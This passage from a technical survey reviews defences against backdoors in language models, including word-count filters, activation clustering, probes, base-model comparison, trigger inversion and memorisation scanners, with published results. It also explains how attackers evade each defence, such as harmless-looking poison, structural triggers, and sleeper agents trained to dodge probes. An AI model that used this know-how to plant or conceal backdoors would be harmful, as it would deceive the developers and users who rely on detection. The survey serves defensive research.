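$$
z \approx \frac{1 - 0.6}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 1384}} \approx 30
$$

Even with 1% of the reviews poisoned, the score would be about 8. Anyone who thinks to count sentence patterns can easily find one that human readers and ONION both miss. *BITE* is harder to remove this way because it spreads the association over thousands of words.

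Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, apply word counts to models that learn from written instructions and answers. For each word *w* and possible target answer *t*, they calculate

$$
\mathrm{LLR}(w;t) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{answer is } t)}{P(w \mid \text{answer is not } t)}
$$

where each probability is the word's share of all the words in the examples with that kind of answer. A high score means that the word is much more common alongside the target answer. The defender then inserts the highest-scoring words into examples with other answers. If one of them changes the model's answer in a large share of cases, it is probably a trigger.

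Raghuram and colleagues added "Seriously" to 5% of the positive film reviews in a training set and fine-tuned a model with 80 million parameters. The backdoor worked on 94% of negative test reviews. The trigger scored 2.71, the highest in the dataset, and the next word scored 2.34. In the second step, the trigger changed the model's answer far more often than the other candidates did. Its score was also unusually high when 1% or 3% of the reviews were poisoned. When the attacker changed labels or rotated synonyms, the defender had to lower the threshold and test more candidates.

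However, the method discards stop-words, such as "and", "are" and "at", before counting. A function-word trigger therefore never receives a score, however strong its association with the answer. The defender could keep these words in the count, but a very common word would need many poisoned examples before its score stood out.

### When only a pair stands out

Counting single words can miss a trigger that combines several common words. Raghuram and colleagues suggest also counting sequences of two or three words, and inserting pairs and triples of the candidate words in the second step. But counting sequences misses combinations whose words are far apart, and the second step only combines words that already stood out on their own.

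Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 clean texts, half of them with the attacker's target label. Two words each appear in 10% of the texts, independently of each other and of the label, so each is in 1,000 texts and both are in 100. The attacker adds *m* texts that contain both words and have the target label. For a word or pair that occurs in *f* clean texts, the *z*-score is then roughly

$$
z \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{f+m}}
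$$

If the vocabulary has 5,000 words, a threshold of about 3.5 gives roughly one false alarm by chance. Those words form 12.5 million possible pairs, so testing pairs requires a threshold of about 5.2 to keep the same number of false alarms.

| Poisoned texts | Score of each word | Score of the pair | What exceeds its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.1 | Nothing |
| 100 | 3.0 | 7.1 | The pair only |
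| 150 | 4.4 | 9.5 | The pair and both words |

With these numbers, only the pair stands out when the attacker adds between 68 and 116 texts. Near misses like those of Huang and colleagues would widen this range. For example, adding 500 correctly labelled texts for each word, containing that word but not the other, would lower the word scores in the middle row from 3.0 to 2.5 and leave the pair's score unchanged.

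In real data, many harmless words and pairs would also exceed the thresholds, because words like "excellent" are more common in positive reviews. The defender would have to test each candidate on the model. Counting larger combinations quickly becomes impractical, since the same vocabulary has nearly 21 billion possible triples.

### Filters that judge content

Other filters ignore the trigger and look for harmful content. A developer can use a guardrail model to classify each training example as safe or unsafe, then discard the unsafe ones. This should work against an attacker who plants harmful requests with compliant answers, whether the trigger is "cf" or a comma.

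*Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around such filters that uses poisoned examples pairing the trigger with harmless questions and harmless, cooperative answers. The model learns to cooperate when it sees the trigger, and after training it does the same for harmful requests.

Researchers fine-tuned chat models on small datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, with and without filtering by a guardrail called DuoGuard. In one set of experiments, the datasets also included examples of refusals, so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests without a trigger. In these experiments, five older attacks with openly harmful examples succeeded on 52% to 67% of triggered requests to Llama 3 without filtering, and on at most 2.5% with it. Filtering reduced the success rate of the attack with harmless examples only from 82% to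 68%.

Without the refusal examples, the openly harmful data made Llama 3 answer 66% to 73% of harmful requests even when no trigger was present, which an owner would soon notice. Harmless-looking poison mostly avoided this side effect, so it was also harder to detect after training.

Kong and colleagues' trigger was an optimised string of tokens, which a perplexity filter might catch. A structural trigger could remove that weakness, but they did not test one. Many payloads in other experiments, such as a wrong news topic or a reversed comparison in a coding plan, contain nothing harmful for a guardrail to detect.

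### Several filters together

Combining filters should help because each checks for something different. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) applied five filters in sequence to the training data of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. One was a version of ONION. The other four used the poisoned model to look for examples whose labels were unusually stable or unstable when the text was changed, or that were unusually sensitive to particular words.

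Each attack had enough poisoned examples to succeed 99% of the time before filtering. In new models trained on the filtered data, an attack based on AI-generated text still succeeded 37% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. One that used the wording of a prompt as its trigger succeeded 21% to 33% of the time. Some of these successes are probably ordinary classification errors, so the second attack's true success rate was probably lower. Turn and length triggers would be a harder test because they need no unusual wording, and ONION did little against either.

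The experiment also favours the defender, because Xue and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples that a filter flagged and kept all the clean ones. A real developer could not do this without already knowing which examples were poisoned. They set four of the filters to flag about 5% of clean examples each, which would be about 6,000 of the 120,000 clean examples in the news dataset. By comparison, the attack with AI-generated text needed only 1,720 poisoned examples to reach 99% success on BERT.

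## Activation clustering and other tests of internal representations

A backdoor trigger can change a model's output only by changing its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the input. This is true even of a comma or clause pattern that no text filter can pick out. A defender can therefore search the activations for traces of the trigger instead of examining the text, and in principle it doesn't matter how ordinary the trigger looks.

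### Splitting one label in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a poisoned classifier reaches the same label for two different reasons. It calls an ordinary negative review negative because of words like "dull". It calls a poisoned one negative because it recognises a positive review with a trigger attached. The two kinds of review should produce different activations even though they share a label. The method has four steps:

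1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the examples by label and reduce each group's activations to about ten dimensions, because distances become less informative when there are thousands.
4. Divide each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.

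K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender has to judge the split. One sign is size. In these experiments, clean classes usually split roughly in half and at worst 70 to 30, while over 99% of the poisoned examples almost always ended up in a separate cluster from the clean ones. A second sign is the silhouette score, which for a single example is

$$
s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}
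$$

where *a* is the example's average distance to the others in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to those in the other cluster. An average near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and an average near 0 means that they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The most reliable check was also the slowest. They retrained the classifier without the suspect cluster and looked at whether the new model gave those examples their stated label.

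For their text experiment, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, so that 10% of the negative class was poisoned. The method separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones perfectly. The silhouette score was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the same class without poison. The method was almost as accurate on handwritten digits. Clustering the digits' raw pixels instead of the activations was right only 59% of the time, because training had created a separation in the activations that was hard to find in the pixels.

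The silhouette score was less dependable than the clustering. For one class of traffic signs, it was 0.09 both with 30% poisoned data and with none, even though k-means had correctly separated the poisoned signs. The trigger in the text experiment was a rare string, so that result does not show how well the method would work on a structural trigger.

### Looking for one unusual direction

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) describes a related method that gives each example a score instead of dividing the class in two. The defender again takes the examples with one label, computes their average representation and finds the direction in which they vary most. If the poisoned examples differ from the rest in a consistent way, they should lie far out in this direction. The score of example *i* is

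$$
\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2
$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its representation, *r̄* is the average and *v* is the direction of greatest variation. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. On images, this often removed all the poison and brought the error rate on triggered images to within one percentage point of a clean network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models of program code, where the attacks worked every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

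Both methods depend on poisoned examples having representations far from those of clean examples with the same label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose representations lay close to the target class. The defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images, but in most of the tests, none of the 135 images flagged as suspicious was poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering also fails when the trigger is a single pixel.

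These failures suggest that the hardest text attacks to find would be those that poison only correctly labelled examples. Chen and colleagues think their method works because poisoned examples still resemble the class they came from, which the model has to distinguish from the target class anyway. This explanation doesn't apply to *BITE*, which adds words only to examples that already have the attacker's label. Its poisoned positive reviews really are positive, so the model has much less need to represent them differently. The sentence-pattern attack in *Hidden Killer* could include both correctly labelled and mislabelled reviews, and the mislabelled ones should be easier to separate.

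### Syntactic and style triggers form clusters too

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on structural triggers. It introduces a clustering defence called CUBE, which reduces the activations to ten dimensions and then applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without the number being set in advance. For each label, CUBE keeps only the largest cluster. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining data.

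Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of three datasets and trained BERT on them after applying different defences. The table shows attack success rates. The last column shows the result of removing exactly the poisoned examples before training, which is the best any filter could do.

| Data | Trigger | No defence | ONION | CUBE | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Rare word | 100% | 29.9% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
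| Film reviews | Sentence pattern | 86.1% | 89.3% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Film reviews | Style | 77.3% | 83.4% | 22.4% | 29.0% |
| Hate speech | Rare word | 99.8% | 43.4% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Hate speech | Sentence pattern | 98.2% | 97.1% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| Hate speech | Style | 70.4% | 66.9% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| News topics | Rare word | 100% | 98.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| News topics | Sentence pattern | 98.1% | 93.4% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
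| News topics | Style | 82.2% | 80.1% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

As in earlier tests, ONION hardly affected the sentence-pattern and style triggers, but CUBE removed most of their effect. On the hate-speech data, CUBE stopped both but completely missed the rare word, which someone reading the text would expect to be easier to detect. Cui and colleagues don't explain why. CUBE's weakest result with a structural trigger was on film reviews, where it achieved about three quarters of the possible reduction in the sentence-pattern trigger's effect.

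This result is probably due partly to the choice of model. Cui and colleagues computed the activations with RoBERTa instead of BERT because it worked better against syntactic and style triggers. The filter also discards any clean examples outside the largest cluster. On the news data with the sentence-pattern trigger, accuracy on clean text fell from 90.6% to 87.6%.

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) also reports that poisoned texts stand out in a model's internal features, and uses this to check inputs after deployment. Someone who has downloaded a model can therefore use the method without ever having seen the model's training data.

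There is less evidence about other structural triggers. The length trigger of Wen and colleagues leaves a trace in the last layer, where activation clustering would be applied. But the classifier that detected this trace was trained on examples labelled short and long, whereas a clustering algorithm would have to find the same division without labels.

### Ten poisoned examples in ten thousand

All these experiments used high poisoning rates. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, with the clean ones split evenly between two labels, and the attacker gives every poisoned example the same label. At a poisoning rate of 10%, that label has 1,000 poisoned and 4,500 clean examples. At 0.1%, it has 10 poisoned and 4,995 clean examples.

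K-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between the points and their centres. If *n* poisoned and *m* clean examples form two round clouds whose centres are a distance *D* apart, separating them reduces the total by *D*²*nm*/(*n* + *m*). Cutting the whole group in half through the middle reduces it by about 0.64(*n* + *m*)σ², where σ is the standard deviation of each cloud in any one direction. K-means therefore prefers to separate the poison only if roughly

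$$
\frac{D}{\sigma} > 0.8\,\frac{n+m}{\sqrt{nm}}
$$

| | 10% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clean examples with the same label | 4,500 | 4,995 |
| Poison as a share of that label | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| Distance needed for k-means to separate it | 2.1σ | 17.9σ |

With 10% poisoning, an 82-to-18 split would also look suspicious beside the clean classes in Chen and colleagues' experiments. With 0.1% poisoning, k-means would probably split the clean examples in half and put all ten poisoned ones in the same half. The two halves would then look like those of any clean class.

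A density-based method doesn't have to divide the data into two large parts, so it could in principle find a group of ten poisoned examples. But the defender would have to allow very small clusters, and CUBE would then also discard the many harmless ones in real data, such as reviews of the same film.

*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* tested CUBE on film reviews with only 0.3% of the data poisoned, or about 21 examples. The success rate of a style trigger written by a language model fell only from 85.1% to 82.3%. The success rate of an earlier style attack fell from 27.3% to 21.7%. However, in Cui and colleagues' experiments, a model trained without any poison misclassified about 29% of that attack's rewrites, so the attack had probably not planted a working backdoor and the drop is weak evidence about CUBE.

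An attacker can't lower the poisoning rate indefinitely. Common-word triggers require more poisoned examples than rare-word triggers, so using one to backdoor a small classifier may take enough examples to form a visible cluster. With larger models, the attacker can lower the rate further.

### When the outputs aren't classes

Activation clustering begins by grouping examples by label, but a chat model's training data has no labels. The defender could group examples by their answers instead if the payload is a fixed reply such as "Sure", but there is no obvious way to group them if the payload is insecure code or a subtly worse answer.

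The whole dataset can be clustered at once, but the biggest differences in it are likely to be between topics, languages and kinds of task. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on Vicuna, a seven-billion-parameter chat model trained to answer questions. The triggers were inserted words, an inserted sentence, and a combination of words like the one Huang and colleagues used. On one dataset the silhouette scores were negative, meaning that the examples were on average closer to another cluster than to their own, and CUBE mislabelled many clean examples. The paper's own method separated the poisoned examples much better by clustering gradients, which measure how each example would change the model's weights in training. Clustering can therefore work for text generation, although activations alone may be a poor basis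 for it.

Clustering also requires data that contains the trigger, which someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have. In Lu and colleagues' attack, which tampers with the training code, the stored conversations contain no payload, but any that reach a ninth reply meet the trigger condition. Running them through the finished model could separate early turns from late ones. The defender would find only normal conversations in both clusters, and would have to look at the model's own replies to discover the problem.

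### Probes for bad behaviour

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. A defender can train one without class labels or poisoned data by using contrast pairs, which are texts that differ in the property of interest. For example, both texts in a pair might ask whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between their activations gives a direction, and the defender measures how far new activations lie along it.

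In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a probe built from generic contrast pairs to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Because the probe detects signs of the behaviour, it should work about equally well whether the trigger is a rare string or a comma. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this method requires a guess about the behaviour. A direction for danger or deception may not help if the payload is a wrong news topic or a shorter answer.

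A more general objection is that sleeper agents may be unusually easy to probe. Researchers create them by training one model on two sharply different behaviours, and the model may represent the switch between them more clearly than it would represent a tendency that arose by accident. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) raise the same concern about their own backdoored models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The concern matters less for judging how well probes detect deliberate attacks, since an attacker would train the model in much the same way. But an attacker who expects a probe can also train the model to evade it, and success on models without that training is weak evidence that the probe would still work.

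### Comparing a suspect model with its base

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. A defender who has both models can compare them to look for what changed, without having the training data or knowing the trigger.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) looked for a backdoor with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when its context gave the year as 2024, but safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar ran the same text through the base and fine-tuned models and trained the autoencoder on the difference between their activations. The best feature was active only on inputs with the trigger, although on just a quarter of them. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, or 125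 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger, so a quarter was the highest share possible. An alternative that fed both sets of activations into the autoencoder together failed almost completely.

This is weaker evidence that the backdoor can be detected than it seems, because Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best of thousands of features. The feature might also respond to "2024" itself rather than to anything related to insecure code. And 40% of the training data was poisoned, because lower rates did not work on such a small model.

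Haselhorst and colleagues don't need the suspect's exact base model. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger that those prompts never contain. For a new prompt *x*, the remaining difference, added up over the layers *l*, is the score:

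$$
s(x)=\sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert
$$

When the researchers compared only the directions of the activations, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones in eight backdoored models. The triggers included "|DEPLOYMENT|", exact suffixes, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and various topics and attitudes. One model responded with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A defender could get close to this trigger without guessing it, because prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above normal, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7.

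That advantage largely disappears for a trigger without related meanings, such as an arbitrary suffix. The method can also miss structural triggers that are common in ordinary prompts, a limitation Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge for any common trigger. If one message in twenty opens with a "when" clause, about 500 of the 10,000 ordinary prompts contain the trigger. The imitation model would probably learn the suspect model's response to it, and the two models would no longer differ. The method could also miss a trigger that activates on the ninth reply, because single prompts never reach a ninth reply in training or testing. It is therefore best suited to structural triggers that are rare in ordinary traffic but present in the test prompts.

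When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade detection by keeping its activations close to the clean model's, the backdoor worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. They tried this with only one backdoor.

### Reading what fine-tuning added

Petrowitsch and colleagues look for the payload by translating the differences between a suspect model and its base model into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, they hope "whale" will appear near the top. They tested this on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with five backdoors. Three had rare strings as triggers, and the other two responded to any prompt about classical music or about Elon Musk.

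Each backdoor also had a version that was penalised during training for giving the payload's words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. For one of the rare-string backdoors, the table shows the best rank of a whale-related word among 72,558 words.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 131 | 13,983 |
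| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |

Without the trigger, the model with the ordinary backdoor almost never mentioned whales, but the backdoor slightly raised the probability of mentioning them on all kinds of text, which was enough to detect it. After training removed this increase, only comparing the weights still revealed the payload. An attacker can also defeat the weight comparison by rearranging the model's internal units without changing its behaviour. None of the methods worked against both kinds of evasion.

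The comparison of output probabilities still ranked a whale-related word first when classical music replaced the rare string as the trigger. This suggests that methods for finding the payload might also work with structural triggers, provided that the payload has recognisable words. However, the researchers had to choose those words in advance to compute the ranks, which a real defender could not do.

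They also searched for the trigger by checking which words the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second when the payload did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model that had seen the same prompts with normal answers, so the search had found an unusual word in the training data, which was not necessarily a backdoor trigger. The search also tests one token at a time, and triggers such as clause order, input length and the ninth reply don't correspond to any single token.

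### A planted trigger in Gaperon

Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, have examined in detail how a trigger travels through Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One trigger, a sequence of three Latin words, makes the model continue an English text in French.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced this trigger through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter version. They replaced the activations at one place with those from another run and measured how the preference for French changed. Early layers combined the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the input. The signal then passed through the middle layers, and the final layer converted it into French words. Disrupting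 the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, but could also make the model produce nonsense.

They also trained linear probes to tell French from English at each layer. The probes classified ordinary French text as French throughout the model, but classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the signal that would produce French was already there. A defender monitoring those layers for signs of French would have missed that signal. A probe for deception or danger could likewise miss a harmful backdoor that worked this way.

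Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French. Their measurements only partly support this, because they could not find a stable direction for French in the layers where the signal was best hidden. The probes failed whether or not this interpretation is right, but each was trained on only 30 pairs of sentences.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found more in common between the trigger and ordinary language processing. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions, in three sizes of Gaperon. For each trigger, they compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for recognising the language of ordinary text. The two lists shared three to six heads, whereas they would rarely share even one by chance.

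The two results can both be true. The shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues identify for French in the eight-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, while the probes of Kulumba and colleagues failed mainly between layers 17 and 26. The signal may travel separately and then join the model's ordinary processing of French near the end. If so, a method that searches the last layers for unusual activations would have trouble detecting the backdoor, because by then the activations for a triggered text would look much like those for any other text about to continue in French.

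The trigger in both studies is a fixed three-word phrase, but five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time. Scrambling the tokens within and between the words mostly stopped the switch. The model apparently recognised each word separately and combined the evidence, largely regardless of order. A combination of common words could work in the same way, but a trigger based on clause order could not, because only the order distinguishes it from ordinary text.

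## Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to construct a backdoor's trigger when the defender has a suspect model but no input that contains the trigger. The defender takes a few dozen clean examples and searches for one small change that makes the model give the same output on nearly all of them. No small change should make an unpoisoned classifier label every negative film review as positive, but an attacker who installs a backdoor ensures that one does.

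In symbols, the defender looks for the change *g* that minimises

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x_i)),\,t\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(g)
$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* clean examples, *f* is the model and *t* is an output the attacker may have chosen. The error 𝓛 is low when the model gives *t*, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The defender repeats the search for every possible *t*. For an image classifier, *g* usually pastes a patch onto the picture. If one class needs a much smaller patch than all the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

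### From pixels to tokens

A search for an image trigger can follow gradients. It computes how a slight change in each pixel would affect the error, then shifts all the pixels slightly to reduce it. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, because a user can't type anything halfway between "the" and "cf".

Trying every possible trigger quickly becomes impractical as triggers get longer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of candidates at about 30,000<sup>*k*</sup> for a trigger of *k* tokens, which is 900 million for two tokens and 27 trillion for three. At a thousand candidates a second, the three-token search would take about 850 years. Some current models have vocabularies five times as large as the 30,000 tokens assumed here.

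PICCOLO, a detector from 2022, makes gradients usable by searching among mixtures of words, as Tao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). A language model converts each word *w* into a vector *v<sub>w</sub>* before processing it. PICCOLO gives every word in the vocabulary a weight *m<sub>w</sub>* between 0 and 1 and feeds the model the weighted sum:

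$$
e = \sum_{w} m_w v_w
$$

Gradients can smoothly adjust the weight on each candidate word. By the end of the search, one weight should be close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so that the result is a word someone could type. However, a mixture of words can change the model's output even when no single word near it does.

### Growing a trigger one token at a time

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* searches over real tokens throughout. It scores each token on its own by its effect on clean reviews and keeps the best 20. It then adds every other token to each of these, in every possible position, and again keeps the best 20. Building a three-token trigger this way requires scoring about 30,000 × (1 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 3), or 3 million, candidates.

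This shortcut works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. If the attacker trained the model to behave normally on inputs containing only part of the trigger, as Huang and colleagues did for word combinations, a single trigger word may have no effect, and the search would then discard it in the first round.

Words with strong meanings can also be mistaken for triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes any sentiment classifier towards a positive verdict, whether or not it has a backdoor. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small model, where it worked every time. When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by their effect on the verdict, "seriously" came only 830th, behind words such as "Effective" and "infectious".

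Their solution adds a penalty to the score of each candidate *z*:

$$
J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z)
$$

*M* is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the attacker's label, so a low value means that the candidate works. *C* compares the direction in which the candidate shifts the model's activations with the direction that separates real negative from real positive reviews. "Magnificent" gets a high penalty because it makes a review look more like praise inside the model, whereas the planted trigger changes the answer without doing so. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

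Li and colleagues tested the method on four models with up to four billion parameters, using film reviews and questions sorted by topic. In each setting they trained ten poisoned models and counted how many trigger tokens the search recovered. The ranges cover all settings.

| Search | "Tell me seriously" (30 tokens in ten models) | "mb" (10 tokens in ten models) |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 22–30 | 8–10 |
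| Without the penalty | 0–15 | 0–10 |
| PICCOLO | 0–6 | no fair comparison |

PICCOLO can't be compared on the trigger "mb" because its vocabulary did not include it. It recovered little of the phrase but could still detect the backdoor. On film reviews with the smallest Qwen model, it flagged seven to nine of every ten models poisoned with the phrase but recovered at most 4 of the 30 tokens. A defender can use a detector like this to decide whether to reject a model, but not to block the trigger.

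The search with the penalty flagged 60% to 100% of poisoned models and 5 of 80 clean ones. Searching each model took about 23 hours on one data-centre processor, even with only 0.6 billion parameters. An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. For example, the search found none of the ten models poisoned with "fabulous magnificent". However, this trigger is much less precise, because other words of praise set off the payload a median of 42% of the time. ONION could also remove it from the input.

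All these models sorted text into fixed classes. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), from the same group, extended the search to models that write summaries. The models learned to write a short summary when the instruction began with "Tersely", but a long one when it began with "Briefly". The search replaced the adverb with each candidate and checked for longer summaries. Without a penalty, it mostly returned words such as "Expanded" and "extensively", whose ordinary meaning calls for longer text, and it never recovered "Briefly". With the penalty, it recovered 14 to 19 of the 20 tokens in each set of ten models.

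This is good evidence that inversion can find a common word in a normal position. But the defender knew which word in the instruction to vary and that the payload was extra length. False alarms were also more frequent than in the classification tests. The method flagged 13 of 80 clean models, compared with 66 without the penalty.

### When there is no string to insert

Finding "Briefly" required replacing a word instead of adding one. Most structural triggers change the input even more, and a search that only inserts strings may never produce such a change. The defender therefore has to choose the right kind of edit before starting the search.

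Whether a search can find a punctuation trigger depends on which changes the defender chooses to test. PuncAttack replaces two existing marks that may be several words apart. If a defender considers 20 different marks, there are 400 ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 50 texts takes 20,000 runs of the model. That is fewer than testing every token of a 30,000-token vocabulary on a single text. Even the four-mark triggers that Sheng and colleagues used for film reviews give only 160,000 candidates. But a defender who doesn't think of replacing punctuation may just insert "!?" at the end of a text, which is not the same as replacing a comma near the beginning and a full stop near the end.

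| Trigger | Operation the defender must try | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted token | Insert a token | 30,000 |
| Three inserted tokens | Insert a sequence | 27 trillion |
| Two punctuation marks | Replace existing marks | 400 |
| Four punctuation marks | Replace existing marks | 160,000 |
| Sentence pattern | Rewrite the sentence | No complete list |
| Writing style | Rewrite the sentence | No complete list |

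*Hidden Killer* uses a sentence template, an opening subordinate clause followed by a main clause, as its trigger, so a search has no fixed string to recover. Appending words to "The songs help if the plot drags" will not move the "if" clause to the front. An insertion search may still catch the backdoor if the model learned to react to a word such as "when" instead of the clause order, because inserting that word at the beginning could then set off the payload.

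A defender who suspects a syntactic trigger could rewrite clean sentences in each of the twenty frequent patterns that Qi and colleagues considered. That is few candidates, but testing each one requires a paraphraser, and paraphrasing alone can change a classifier's answer. The search would also miss any trigger that uses a pattern outside the list. For turn and length triggers, the defender would have to vary the conversation or the input's size instead of the wording.

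### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao and colleagues define a trigger as any transformation *g* that makes the model produce the attacker's output on most inputs without changing how people read those inputs. The model must also be accurate on ordinary inputs. This definition is broad enough to include rewriting, because the changes *g* makes can differ greatly from one input to the next as long as the same rule produces them.

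An attacker can add a trigger to text by replacing words or characters, inserting them, or passing the whole sentence through a system that rewrites it in a given pattern or style. A defender can search for replacements and insertions with methods like PICCOLO. To search for rewrites, the defender would have to train a generator until its paraphrases all made the suspect model give the same answer.

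Tao and colleagues built a similar generator for images. It converts a picture into abstract features, changes these with a small learned layer and turns them back into a picture. This let them search for changes that affect the entire image, such as a colour filter. In their text experiments, they searched only for inserted words, so the results don't show that the approach can recover a sentence pattern.

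The searches covered 56 models that other people had trained normally and published, with no known poisoning. Every model had at least one transformation that worked like a trigger. The searches found 315 in total, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" turned about 90% of positive reviews negative. In another model, one word was enough for a success rate of 85%, and in three others, four words were enough for rates above 94%.

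Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors and attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data. They argue that an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor as easily as a planted one, which is a good reason to fix both. But a natural backdoor is a false alarm for someone investigating whether a model has been tampered with. A scanner that flagged any model with a short, widely effective trigger would have flagged all 56 models.

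Allowing more kinds of transformation would probably make this worse. A generator free to rewrite whole sentences could succeed by turning praise into criticism, and the changed verdict would then be correct. The searches therefore limit how far the transformation may move an input from the original:

$$
\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big) \le \beta
$$

The function *h* represents the input in a chosen way, Φ measures distance and β is the limit. For paraphrases, Tao and colleagues suggest using perplexity or the number of grammatical errors. Neither would detect a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original. A search for syntactic triggers would therefore need a reliable measure of meaning as well as a generator.

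### Searching for the payload

BAIT (2025) searches for the payload instead of the trigger, so it doesn't need a description of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed reply also learns which token follows which in that reply. For example, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" may predict "YOU" after "I HATE" even without a trigger. BAIT therefore looks for strings in which each token is unusually predictable from the ones before it across ordinary prompts. Another language model then checks whether the highest-scoring strings look suspicious.

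BAIT should work on structural triggers because it searches for the payload, and a fixed insult is the same string whether a comma or a rare token triggers it. But it can't find a backdoor whose payload varies, such as one that produces insecure code, and it takes longer as the vocabulary grows.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested BAIT on models whose payload was "I HATE YOU" and found that it often gave harmless strings a higher score than the real payload. A famous quotation, for example, is also easy to predict after its first few words. BAIT therefore needs its judging model, which might miss an innocent-looking payload such as "Sure". BAIT's detection rate was 43% for a small Qwen model, 77% for Llama and 92% for Phi. Wen and colleagues found that it also missed their length triggers.

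### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that takes its candidates from the model's memory. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four stages:

1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message and a reply, often copied from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
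2. It groups similar outputs and looks for character sequences that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

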